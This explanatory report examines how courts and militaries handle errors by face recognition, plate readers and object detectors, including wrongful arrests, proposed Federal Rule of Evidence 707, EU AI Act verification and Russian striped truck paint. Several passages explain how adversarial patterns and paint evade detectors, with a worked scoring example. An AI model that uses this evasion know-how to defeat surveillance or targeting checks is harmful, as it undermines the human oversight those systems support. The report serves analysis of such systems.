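An officer can follow up a lead of any strength, and even a lead that is usually wrong can be worth having. In News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, Robert Swanson, police chief of the Cleveland suburb of Middleburg Heights, says of face recognition results, "It's not evidence, it's not evidentiary." He uses them to give officers a direction. When the investigator in the earlier example searched the logs of 100 gates for one car, a report had a 28% chance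 of being right. That is enough to justify opening the picture, but it is a poor reason to handcuff the driver.

To stop a car, officers need reasonable suspicion, based on specific facts that point to that car or the people in it. To arrest someone or get a warrant, they need probable cause, which the US Supreme Court has described as a "fair probability" and declined to express as a percentage. At trial, a judge decides whether the jury can hear the evidence, and the jury may convict only if the case as a whole leaves no reasonable doubt.

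When an officer copies a face recognition match from a lead sheet into a warrant application, the match is no more reliable, but an error does far more harm. Many of the explicit rules on face recognition concern this step.

### State laws on face matches

Several states limit what officers may do with a face match, and so do the Detroit police, under a 2024 settlement.

| Place | Use of a match | What else officers need |
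|---|---|---|
| Washington, Colorado, Alabama | Can count towards probable cause, but not alone | Other lawfully obtained information or evidence |
| Maryland | Can count towards probable cause for a warrant or at a preliminary hearing, but not alone | Additional evidence, independently obtained |
| Virginia | Cannot appear in a warrant application as a ground for probable cause | A complete case without the match |
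| Detroit police | Cannot justify an arrest, even with a line-up that directly follows it | Independent and reliable evidence before any line-up |

In Washington, an officer could argue that a witness who picks the software's candidate out of a line-up supplies the "other" evidence. But the witness's choice is not independent of the match, as the earlier shopkeeper example showed. Maryland's wording is stricter, though an officer there might still call the witness independent.

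Detroit's rule deals with this directly. The city agreed to it after police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition had produced his name, and a security contractor then picked him from a set of photographs. She had seen only the video of the theft, so her identification and the software's match were based on the same footage.

A Florida proposal that failed in 2026 would have required police to have a basis for a line-up other than the match. Under that rule, the shopkeeper's "yes" would have been much stronger evidence. But police sometimes have only a video and a witness. The rule would require them to find a phone record, a receipt or a distinctive jacket before asking her, and in some cases they would find nothing and a guilty man would go free.

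In a shoplifting case in Middleburg Heights, officers ran store footage through Clearview AI, a search engine that indexes billions of pictures from social media and mugshot sites, and compared the results with a photograph from the state's vehicle licensing office. That comparison adds little, because it uses the same face. Police say the man came back to the store two weeks later in the same clothes, which are evidence separate from the face match.

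These rules apply when software has returned a candidate. They don't cover a search that returns no one or a camera that never detected a face. Virginia's statute comes closest, because it lets a defendant use a match as exculpatory evidence, for instance if the software matched the footage to someone else. But it covers only matches, so a defendant can't use it when the software simply failed to match him.

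### Arrests without corroboration

In January 2025 the Washington Post published an investigation of 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their face recognition searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence linking them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. The 23 departments aren't a random sample, so the findings don't establish how common the practice is, but they do show that written rules often fail to stop it.

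The Post knew of eight wrongful arrests at the time. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project has since counted at least 16, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report. Both figures are minimums because they leave out innocent people who take plea deals or never learn that they were identified by software.

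The case of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, is among the best documented. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to withdraw money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that an investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, which returned Lipps's social media picture as a possible match. The Fargo police then obtained a warrant, and officers arrested her at gunpoint in July while she was babysitting.

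The Fargo detectives misunderstood which images the software had compared. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, says they wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance photographs. West Fargo had submitted only the picture on the card, and a thief can carry a card with somebody else's face on it. Even a perfect face matcher would have identified the person in the picture without showing who had used the card.

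Lipps spent nearly six months in custody, although part of her time in a Tennessee jail also concerned unrelated probation violations. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December 2025, after her lawyer produced bank records that supported her claim that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. The records, which existed before the arrest, were the kind of corroboration that does not come from an image. Under the formula from the previous section, requesting them was clearly worthwhile, since it might have taken hours and an innocent woman lost months of her life.

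In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and its detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that her complaint alleges Heck sought the warrant without corroborating the match. The complaint also cites West Fargo and state policies that bar officers from relying on a match alone. According to FOX 9, it alleges that a West Fargo investigator had the same lead and did not seek a warrant.

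According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city of Fargo concedes in its answer to the lawsuit that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no training of its own. It denies that detectives relied on the match alone or misdescribed it, and claims qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. No court has ruled yet. Whatever the outcome, the case shows a weakness in rules that bind one agency at a time, because the department that ran the search had a policy but the lead went to a department that didn't. Fargo has since stopped using information from West Fargo's system and added oversight of such leads.

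The same problem can arise in a warrant application. Cleveland police were investigating the murder of Blake Story, who died in February 2024. A face search of store video recorded five days after the killing pointed to Qeyeon Tolbert, and a detective obtained a warrant to search his apartment. Tolbert's lawyer, Brian Fallon, told News 5 Cleveland that the application did not properly disclose the use of artificial intelligence, and that Clearview's results carried a disclaimer against using them in court filings. The court suppressed the evidence from the search, and Fallon is still fighting the murder charge.

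Under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Franks v. Delaware*, a court can invalidate a warrant if an officer knowingly or recklessly gave the judge false information that the finding of probable cause depended on. Many courts treat serious omissions the same way. A judge who reads only that investigators "identified" the suspect has no reason to ask what evidence they have besides the face search that produced the name.

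Disclosure matters more as face searches become routine. Middleburg Heights, with 15,000 residents, ran 1,377 searches in 2025, mostly for theft. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, ran 975 for 158 police agencies in nearly six months.

### Stops after a plate reader alert

Plate readers check every passing plate against a list of wanted vehicles, and an alert can lead to a stop within minutes. In 2009 a reader in San Francisco misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's plate, which produced the number of a stolen truck. Green was driving a Lexus, but a sergeant stopped her without comparing the plate or the vehicle with the alert, and officers handcuffed her at gunpoint. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a jury could find the stop unlawful and sent the case back for trial.

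Reading the plate correctly isn't enough either. In 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and four girls out of their car at gunpoint and handcuffed some of them. The number on her Colorado plate matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Comparing the state and the kind of vehicle would have taken an officer a few seconds. The city later agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

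Even when a reader is highly accurate, many of its alerts can be wrong, because few passing cars are wanted. Suppose a reader checks 10,000 plates in a shift, two of which are on the list, and misreads 1% of all plates. If one misread in 50 matches another listed plate, the 100 misreads produce two false alerts, about as many as the true ones. With the 87.88% whole-plate accuracy of the embedded reader described earlier, there would be about 24 false alerts for every two true ones. In a trial that police in Vallejo, California, reported in 2018, more than a third of alerts were misreads. A supplier's accuracy figure for all plates therefore doesn't measure how often an alert is right.

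Officers catch most misreads by checking the plate against the picture, but this doesn't catch cloned plates, because the plate in the picture matches the one on the list. Comparing the car's make and colour catches careless cloning, unless the cloner copied the plate of an identical car.

A correct plate also doesn't show who is driving. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court let an officer stop a car whose registered owner had a revoked licence, on the assumption that the owner was driving, because nothing suggested otherwise. The Court noted that the assumption would fail if, for example, the officer knew the owner was in his sixties but saw a driver in her twenties. An officer who relies on a camera instead of looking through the windscreen may miss such evidence.

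No comparable cases test a decision to let a car pass. An officer needs a legal ground to stop a car but not to ignore one, so if a driver alters a plate and the plate reader gives no alert, nobody brings the mistake to a judge. Courts therefore mostly see errors that led police to act, not the missed detections that hiding attacks cause.

### The test for expert evidence

At trial, the main American filter for technical evidence is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It covers experts, and the party that calls one has to show that it is more likely than not that:

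- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury or judge,
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Under *Daubert*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision behind this test, a judge may consider whether anyone has tested the method and what its known error rate is, so lawyers can already argue about that rate. For an object detector, a lawyer should ask whether the rate includes people who were trying to evade it.

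In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, describes a gap in how they cover machine output. Rule 702 applies to an expert who relies on software, but it isn't clear that the rule applies to anyone when an officer who merely "pressed the button" presents the result of a face search. A party can also submit machine output with a certificate under Rule 902(13), which establishes that the record is authentic but not that it is correct. The rule against hearsay probably doesn't help, because its purpose is to allow cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

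### Proposed Rule 707

The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine output that a party presents without an expert. The first draft exempted simple scientific instruments, and National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives thermometers and scales as examples. Many commenters found the exemption vague and unnecessary, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

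The word "simple" causes difficulty because it can describe how an instrument looks to its user. A plate reader gives an officer seven characters, much as a scale gives a shopkeeper a weight. But the print on a shirt can affect a detector's error, while a scale's error barely depends on what it weighs. An operator who wanted to avoid a hearing could have argued that a familiar roadside camera was a simple instrument.

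In the revised draft, the committee dropped the exemption and excluded from the rule only facts that a judge may accept without proof because nobody can reasonably dispute them. A detector's reliability against people who try to evade it is plainly open to dispute. The new draft also covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. It would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

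In May 2025, the Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing the proposal, and it later sent a 13-page letter predicting harm to litigation. The American Association for Justice feared that judges would apply the higher standard to surveillance footage and location data, which they now admit routinely. Others objected that poorer parties may not be able to afford technical experts. Some supporters, including the ACLU, argued that prosecutors in criminal cases are already presenting AI output without experts.

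Footage needs no special rule because a jury can look at it, but a detector's log is a list of a model's conclusions. An expert's fee is a barrier for a defendant with little money. But without a rule requiring the prosecution to show that the detector's output is reliable, that defendant would have to discover its weaknesses alone.

The public could comment until 16 February 2026. On 7 May the committee revised the draft, which would then need another round of comments, but decided not to publish it for comment. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the committee, left the draft for further study. U.S. Courts (2026) still listed the rule as under consideration in September.

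Experts then discussed the proposal with the committee in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panel struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Until the rules change, Rule 702 applies when an expert testifies, and judges must handle other evidence under the older rules.

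### Would such a test bring out evasion?

Furman's committee lists questions that a judge would usually consider under Rule 707. Several could expose a weakness to adversarial patterns if a lawyer pressed them:

| Question for the judge | What a lawyer could ask about a detector |
|---|---|
| Does the training data represent the people in this case? | Did it include anyone wearing adversarial clothing? |
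| Did anyone validate the system in sufficiently similar circumstances? | Did testers try to evade it at this distance and angle, and in this light? |
| What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can someone reproduce the output? | Does the raw footage survive, and can someone run the same model version on it again? |
| Have independent evaluators had access? | Did they attack the system with full knowledge of its defences? |

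None of the committee's questions is about evasion. A supplier could show excellent results for thousands of ordinary pedestrians, and a judge who has never heard of adversarial patterns might well accept that the circumstances were similar to those in the case. Under the revised rule, the court would see evidence about evasion only if somebody thought to ask for it.

Whether a party has reason to raise evasion depends on who presents the evidence and what it shows. When a prosecutor presents a detection of the defendant, the defence will look for false matches, and hiding patterns make little difference to those. When a defendant presents an empty log as an alibi, the prosecutor has a reason to raise evasion. But if a prosecutor presents an empty log to contradict a defendant who says he walked past the camera, the defence's best argument is usually that the system simply missed him, because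 few defendants will want to tell a jury that they were wearing a garment made to defeat the police's cameras.

The jury might not hear a general warning that AI detection can be evaded. In its notes on deepfakes (images or recordings fabricated with AI), the committee cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019). In that case, an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. A judge could exclude a video of Swearingen's Toyota for the same reason if there were no evidence that the driver in the case had used a wrap.

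The committee is holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. The party alleging a fabrication would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find one, and the other side would then have to prove that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft doesn't cover adversarial patterns, because footage of a car wrapped in one is authentic. The two steps would also work badly when a detector misses a car, because if the miss left no picture, the party alleging evasion would need another camera or a witness to make the initial showing.

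In a survey of 931 judges, only 15 reported a deepfake challenge, and the committee thinks this is too few to justify a rule for now.

### Two people in the EU, and a presumption in England

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires human checks on remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate for police, border, migration or asylum work, where an error can deprive someone of their freedom. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

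The second person helps only to the extent that the two judge independently. If two reviewers like those in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment made unrelated errors, both would accept 0.21 × 0.21 = 4.4% of false matches at the strictest setting and 0.67 × 0.67 = 45% of true ones. The likelihood ratio of their agreement would be about 10, compared with 3 for one reviewer. If the same lookalikes fooled both, the ratio would stay at 3. The rule requires separate verification, which should keep the second reviewer from copying the first, but it can't prevent both from mistaking the same lookalike for a match.

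The two reviewers required by Article 14(5) verify identifications the system has made. If a hiding attack stops the system from identifying anyone, they have nothing to verify. The article also doesn't apply to a detector that reports only "person" or "car", because that isn't biometric identification.

In England and Wales, criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to prove that the machine had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts returned to an older common-law presumption about mechanical instruments. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on its Horizon accounting system, which had faults that made it report shortfalls that didn't exist. The defendants had to point to a fault in a system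 that only the Post Office and its supplier could examine.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption that computers work correctly. It proposed to concentrate on evidence that software generates rather than material that a device merely records. Under that distinction, a detector's log would count as generated evidence and its footage as recorded material. Reform would help a defendant facing a wrong plate reading, but it may not help much with evasion. A detector that misses someone in a patterned coat hasn't malfunctioned, because its code, camera and model are working as they did in the acceptance test. A prosecutor could therefore prove that the computer worked correctly even though the log was wrong about whether someone was there.

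### When the evidence is an empty log

Under Rule 803(7) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party can use the absence of an entry in a regularly kept business record, such as a shop's sales ledger, to show that something didn't happen. The rule, which predates object detectors, excludes the evidence if the opponent shows that the source of the information or other circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

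The rule that lets a missing business record count as evidence that something didn't happen is an exception to the hearsay rule, which probably doesn't apply to a machine's output. A judge might still reason the same way about a detector, but the comparison is misleading. A clerk who makes a sale knows that it happened and has a duty to write it down. A detector doesn't know about the cars it misses, so "the system records every car" means only every car it detects. The rule also leaves the opponent to show that the record is untrustworthy, even though the operator has the miss rate, if anybody measured it, and the opponent usually doesn't.

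Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less probable. At the gate, an empty log is about 1.6 times as probable if no car passed as if a car with a working pattern did, so it is very weak evidence but still relevant. A judge can exclude relevant evidence if its risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, but someone has to explain why an empty log is misleading.

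Rule 707 might not help even if the committee revived it. The draft covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. Someone who watched the gate all night and testified that no car came would be an ordinary witness, so a prosecutor could argue that an empty log needs no expert either. The better reply is that the log records a model's scores staying below a threshold, not a person's observations, and only someone who knows the model's miss rate can explain what those scores imply about the gate. The draft doesn't settle the point, and its discussion concerns the output software produces, not the absence of output.

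Lawyers can obtain the missing information under the existing rules if they ask before the operator deletes the footage. They need the software version and threshold for the night in question, proof that the camera was running, any site tests, and the continuous recording if there is one. If the operator has never measured how often the camera misses a car, an expert has no basis for saying that the empty log makes a visit 20 times less likely, and should say that the log's weight as evidence is unknown.

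## Verifying a target in war

Unlike a court, which examines a detector's output after the event, a drone operator may have to act on it within seconds, and an error can kill people before anyone reviews it. In the spring of 2026, Russian forces began painting trucks in a way that seems meant to influence detectors' output.

### Stripes on Russian trucks

Photographs of the trucks spread on social media in late May. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identifies them as heavy Urals and KAMAZes with at least two paint schemes, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The white paint covers most of each truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres, which the laboratory camouflage described earlier left bare.

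The paint is probably meant to mislead the software on Ukrainian drones. Ukraine has been attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, a Hornet operator reportedly picks an object, which software may have flagged, and the drone then flies into it on its own. One operator could therefore oversee several drones. Newdick thinks the paint is aimed at the search phase, when software flags objects, rather than the final approach.

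Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels, so zebra stripes missing from its training images "would certainly have an effect". Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin thinks the tactic may be more effective than many people realise. In UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), he adds that an AI model "may not realize what it is looking at". RUSI, a London defence institute, is more cautious in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), saying the effect depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on whether the drone also has a thermal camera.

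These are informed opinions, and no published figures compare how often the same software detects striped and plain trucks. Russia used a similar tactic in 2023, when it laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A US Central Command official later said that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

### Unfamiliar paint and optimised patterns

The simplified detector used earlier, which adds up evidence and converts the sum into a score, can illustrate the mechanism that De Cubber and Humphreys describe. In an invented example, dark green paint adds 1.5 to the sum for "military truck", the outline of the cab and cargo bed adds 1.2, the wheels add 0.8, and a constant subtracts 1.0. The sum is 2.5 and the score 0.92. If stripes remove the contributions of the colour and the wheels, the sum falls to 0.2 and the score to 0.55. A system with a threshold of 0.75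 would then no longer flag the truck, but one with a threshold of 0.25 still would.

The designer of an optimised pattern removes familiar evidence and also searches for pixels that count against "truck". If these subtract another 3, the score drops to about 0.06. The painters of the Russian trucks may have had no detector to test on. Their stripes could have a large effect on one model, none on another, and a different effect after an update. An unfamiliar texture can even raise a score by accident, since training does not determine how a detector responds to anything absent from its training data.

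White stripes on a dark truck are much easier for a person to see than plain green. Newdick therefore thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a drone's camera. He adds that developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Humphreys says this would take thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the paint, forcing developers to start again.

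Training drones to target stripes would also put civilian trucks at risk. A striped truck is almost certainly military only as long as the army alone paints its trucks that way. RFE/RL notes that civilian and military vehicles share the roads under attack, and a haulage company with boldly painted trucks would not know that they had begun to look like targets.

### The duty to verify

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or civilian object. They must also take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target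 is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

Many states interpret "feasible" as whatever is practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A check that takes an hour may be feasible when the target is a bridge, but not when it is a rocket launcher about to fire.

Under Article 50, a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 applies a similar presumption to objects normally used by civilians, such as houses and schools, when an attacker is unsure whether they serve a military purpose. Neither article sets a percentage for how much doubt is enough. The United Kingdom declared on ratifying the Protocol that it would apply the presumption about persons only if substantial doubt remained after an assessment.

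A confidence score can't settle whether there is doubt in this sense. An officer who knows that a detector has never been tried on striped trucks or local buses still has reason for doubt when it gives a score of 0.95.

States that have not joined the Protocol must also verify their targets. In its 2005 study of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that every party to a conflict must do everything feasible to verify its targets. The ICRC is less definite about cases of doubt. In the study's commentary, it calls for a careful assessment of whether there are enough indications to justify an attack, and says that nobody may automatically attack a person who merely looks dubious.

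The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, but its military's Law of War Manual long denied that customary law presumed civilian status. That changed with a 2023 revision, which instructs forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

Türkiye is another state outside the Protocol. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of a speech in Geneva on 4 September 2026, its delegate accepted a set of agreed points on autonomous weapons on condition that nobody treats them as settled customary law. The delegate also said that the points don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Coalition allies may therefore accept the same sentence about human control but understand it differently.

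### US policy on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need this approval.

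Under those definitions, a drone that attacks a truck its operator has picked is semi-autonomous, even if software found the truck. The distinction depends heavily on what the operator does when a box appears on the screen. The directive binds the US military, so it doesn't govern how Ukraine uses an American-made drone.

The Pentagon directive's rule on testing is more useful to a buyer. Developers must show that a system works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Striped paint is realistic and very cheap, so a test with only plain green trucks would not meet that standard. The Pentagon can replace the directive at any time, so anyone who relies on it should check for a later version.

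### What states agreed in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. A report finished by a group of experts in September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But after states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes, the final text no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

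A paper the Red Cross submitted in August, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep a requirement that the functions that identify and select targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". The deleted requirement would have given lawyers a direct reason to ask how a detector performs on painted trucks or unfamiliar buses. The group's chairman says in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the risk-reduction measures still rest on a requirement that users can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. An operator who doesn't know a detector's error rates would struggle to meet that requirement too, though its wording leaves more room for argument.

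The text defines these weapons by what they can do. The chairman explained at the 4 September session that if soldiers pick a particular formation, they have chosen the targets themselves. If they give the system only a category, and it identifies, selects and engages objects on its own, it counts as an autonomous weapon. A drone sent to attack "military trucks on this road" would fit that description, and could do so even if its detector were bad at telling trucks from buses.

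The member states met in November to decide what to do next. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

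In News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, says a binding instrument is "still open". Until states agree on one, operators have to check what the existing law of war and national policies require.

### If the detector misses a painted truck

If a detector misses a truck, the attacker suffers a military loss but breaks no rule about verification, because nobody attacks the truck. The legal risk comes from what the attacker does to make up for that loss.

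Suppose that 50 striped trucks and 1,000 civilian vehicles use a road. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector flags 20 of the trucks and wrongly flags 2 civilian vehicles as military. To catch more trucks, a commander lowers the threshold to 0.4. The detector now flags 40 of the trucks, but also 30 civilian vehicles. The civilian share of flagged vehicles has risen from 9% to 43%, and the operator who approves targets may not know that anyone changed the setting. These numbers are invented, but any detector whose scores for the two groups overlap will show the same effect to some degree.

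The better remedy is a second source that the paint doesn't affect, because it finds more trucks without flagging more buses. A person watching the full video can spot a striped truck at a glance, if the link carries the video and the person isn't also watching several other drones. An infrared camera may be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths, as Newdick notes, although thermal detectors can be attacked in other ways.

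### If the detector labels a civilian bus as military

De Cubber cites this case as the reason to keep a targeting system's categories narrow. Developers who train it on military buses don't want it to apply the same label to school buses. In the earlier example, an error rate of only 0.5% put ten of 2,000 passing buses on the target list.

The operator has little time to catch the error. If a drone flies at 30 metres a second and flags a vehicle 900 metres away, it could hit the vehicle 30 seconds later. If five drones flag something at once, their operator has about six seconds for each. Only some second sources are fast enough to check in that time. The times in the table are rough estimates.

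| Second source | Time needed | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video, without the box and label | A few seconds | Windows, markings, passengers getting on | Who is inside a closed vehicle |
| Thermal camera on the same drone | A few seconds | A warm engine, people in the open | Whether the vehicle is military |
| Another pass from a different side | 10 to 60 seconds | Markings hidden in the first view | Whether the army is using the vehicle |
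| Bus routes and protected sites, loaded before the flight | A few seconds | Whether civilian traffic is likely there | Whether this vehicle is part of it |
| A unit or drone that has followed the vehicle | Seconds to minutes | Where it came from and who boarded | What has changed since |

The six seconds result from decisions about how many drones one person would oversee and how close a drone would be when the operator had to approve an attack. Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as to the person who launches it, so a planner can't create a rush and then cite it as the reason checking wasn't feasible. If a drone can circle for another minute and the truck will be on the same road for an hour, the operator usually has time to look again. Air defences, jamming or a low battery may remove that extra minute, and the operator then has to choose between attacking with less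 information and letting the vehicle go. If real doubt remains about whether a bus is civilian, the Protocol's presumption favours letting it go.

A detector can also correctly identify an object that is no longer a military target. The Red Cross describes a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time but had returned to civilian use before the strike. The detector may recognise the bus correctly, and the report that it carried troops may have been true that morning, but the bus is no longer a military target. This is why the organisation wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. An ordinary KAMAZ lorry could be military or civilian, because civilian firms use them too.

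The choose-and-attack design makes this problem worse if the drone stops sending video after the operator has chosen a target, or if the operator can't call off the attack. The duty to cancel an attack has little effect if nobody can see the passengers getting off. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the September text included the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon among the required measures.

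### If the detector reports no civilians

Suppose a detector has correctly found a military truck outside a village and draws no boxes around people. Article 50 governs how an attacker must treat a person whose status is in doubt, but it doesn't help determine whether anyone is there. The relevant duty is to take feasible precautions against harming bystanders, and a "person" detector's failure to find anyone is often weak evidence that no bystanders are present.

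In a hypothetical strike, there is a 30% chance that civilians are within the blast radius. If some are, the detector misses all of them 40% of the time, because people are small from above and trees hide them. If none are, it correctly reports no civilians 95% of the time. A report of no civilians therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42, which lowers the chance that civilians are there from 30% to about 15%. If the likely bystanders are indoors, the detector might miss them 90% of the time, and the same report would lower the chance only to 29%, though the log would read "no civilians detected" in both cases.

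Civilians have little reason to hide from a system meant to spare them, but someone wearing patterned clothing to avoid surveillance cameras might go undetected by this one as well. If an attacker's estimate of likely harm included only the people the detector confirmed, it would leave that person out.

The quickest second source of evidence is the uncropped image. Software tends to crop the image around the target, so the operator may see the truck in detail but not the bus stop beside it. The operator can zoom out, and planners can supply what a camera can't show, such as which houses are occupied and when the market opens. If the truck is moving, the attacker can also wait until it reaches an empty stretch of road, which reduces the danger to people whether or not a detector would have detected them.

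### What a human approval verifies

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. Some experts suggest that the Hornet drone can find and attack targets by itself, which could be true even if Ukraine always has a human authorise its strikes. The UT Austin Radionavigation Lab also writes that remote human operators still fly battlefield drones.

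An operator who sees a cropped image captioned "military truck" can confirm that the box contains a vehicle, and usually that it is a truck. The image may not show whether the truck belongs to an army, and it does not show who is standing outside the frame. If the operator approves the strike anyway, the decision depends on the software's label for those points, and the operator's approval adds no evidence about them.

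If operators reject 7 in 10 wrongly flagged buses, they still approve 3 of the 10 in the earlier example. As with the two reviewers under the EU's AI Act, a second person helps only if they judge independently, which here means watching the raw video instead of looking at the same crop and caption.

A force can measure how often operators reject false labels before it sends them into combat. In exercises, supervisors can mix civilian vehicles falsely labeled "military truck" into the operators' feeds, at the speed and workload of a real mission, and count how often operators approve them. If operators approve nearly everything the software flags, their approval verifies very little, whatever the rules of engagement require. The same exercises should include real targets that operators have to find without the software's help, since they may otherwise learn to reject too much.

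### The case for machine identification

Russia told the CCW in September that autonomous weapons already offer big advantages, because they can significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law is concerned with. It gave no evidence there and was arguing against new restrictions. The United States argued in more detail in a 2018 paper for the same talks that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and make commanders more aware of civilians nearby.

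The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine data from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin also points out that people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe. He links this tendency to a US warship's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed 290 people.

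Humans make errors too, and a pilot watching grainy video after ten hours on duty may do worse than software at identifying ordinary vehicles. Evasion most directly tests Arkin's argument about holding fire, which works if the software's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. If a striped truck scores 0.55, the drone would wait. But if the software mistakes a bus for a military truck with a score of 0.95, nothing would make the drone hold fire. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) warns that the users of autonomous weapons, too, likely won't know who or what the weapon will strike.

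The case for machine identification is stronger when it is used as a veto. A separate detector could search the whole picture for buses, ambulances and people, and stop or delay the attack if it found any. False detections would lead to some missed opportunities, but missed detections would leave the operator no worse off, as long as nobody treated the absence of a detection as clearance to fire. If the detector recognised 80% of buses, it would miss about two of the ten mislabelled ones. The real number would probably be higher, because two detectors using the same camera tend to fail on the same buses.

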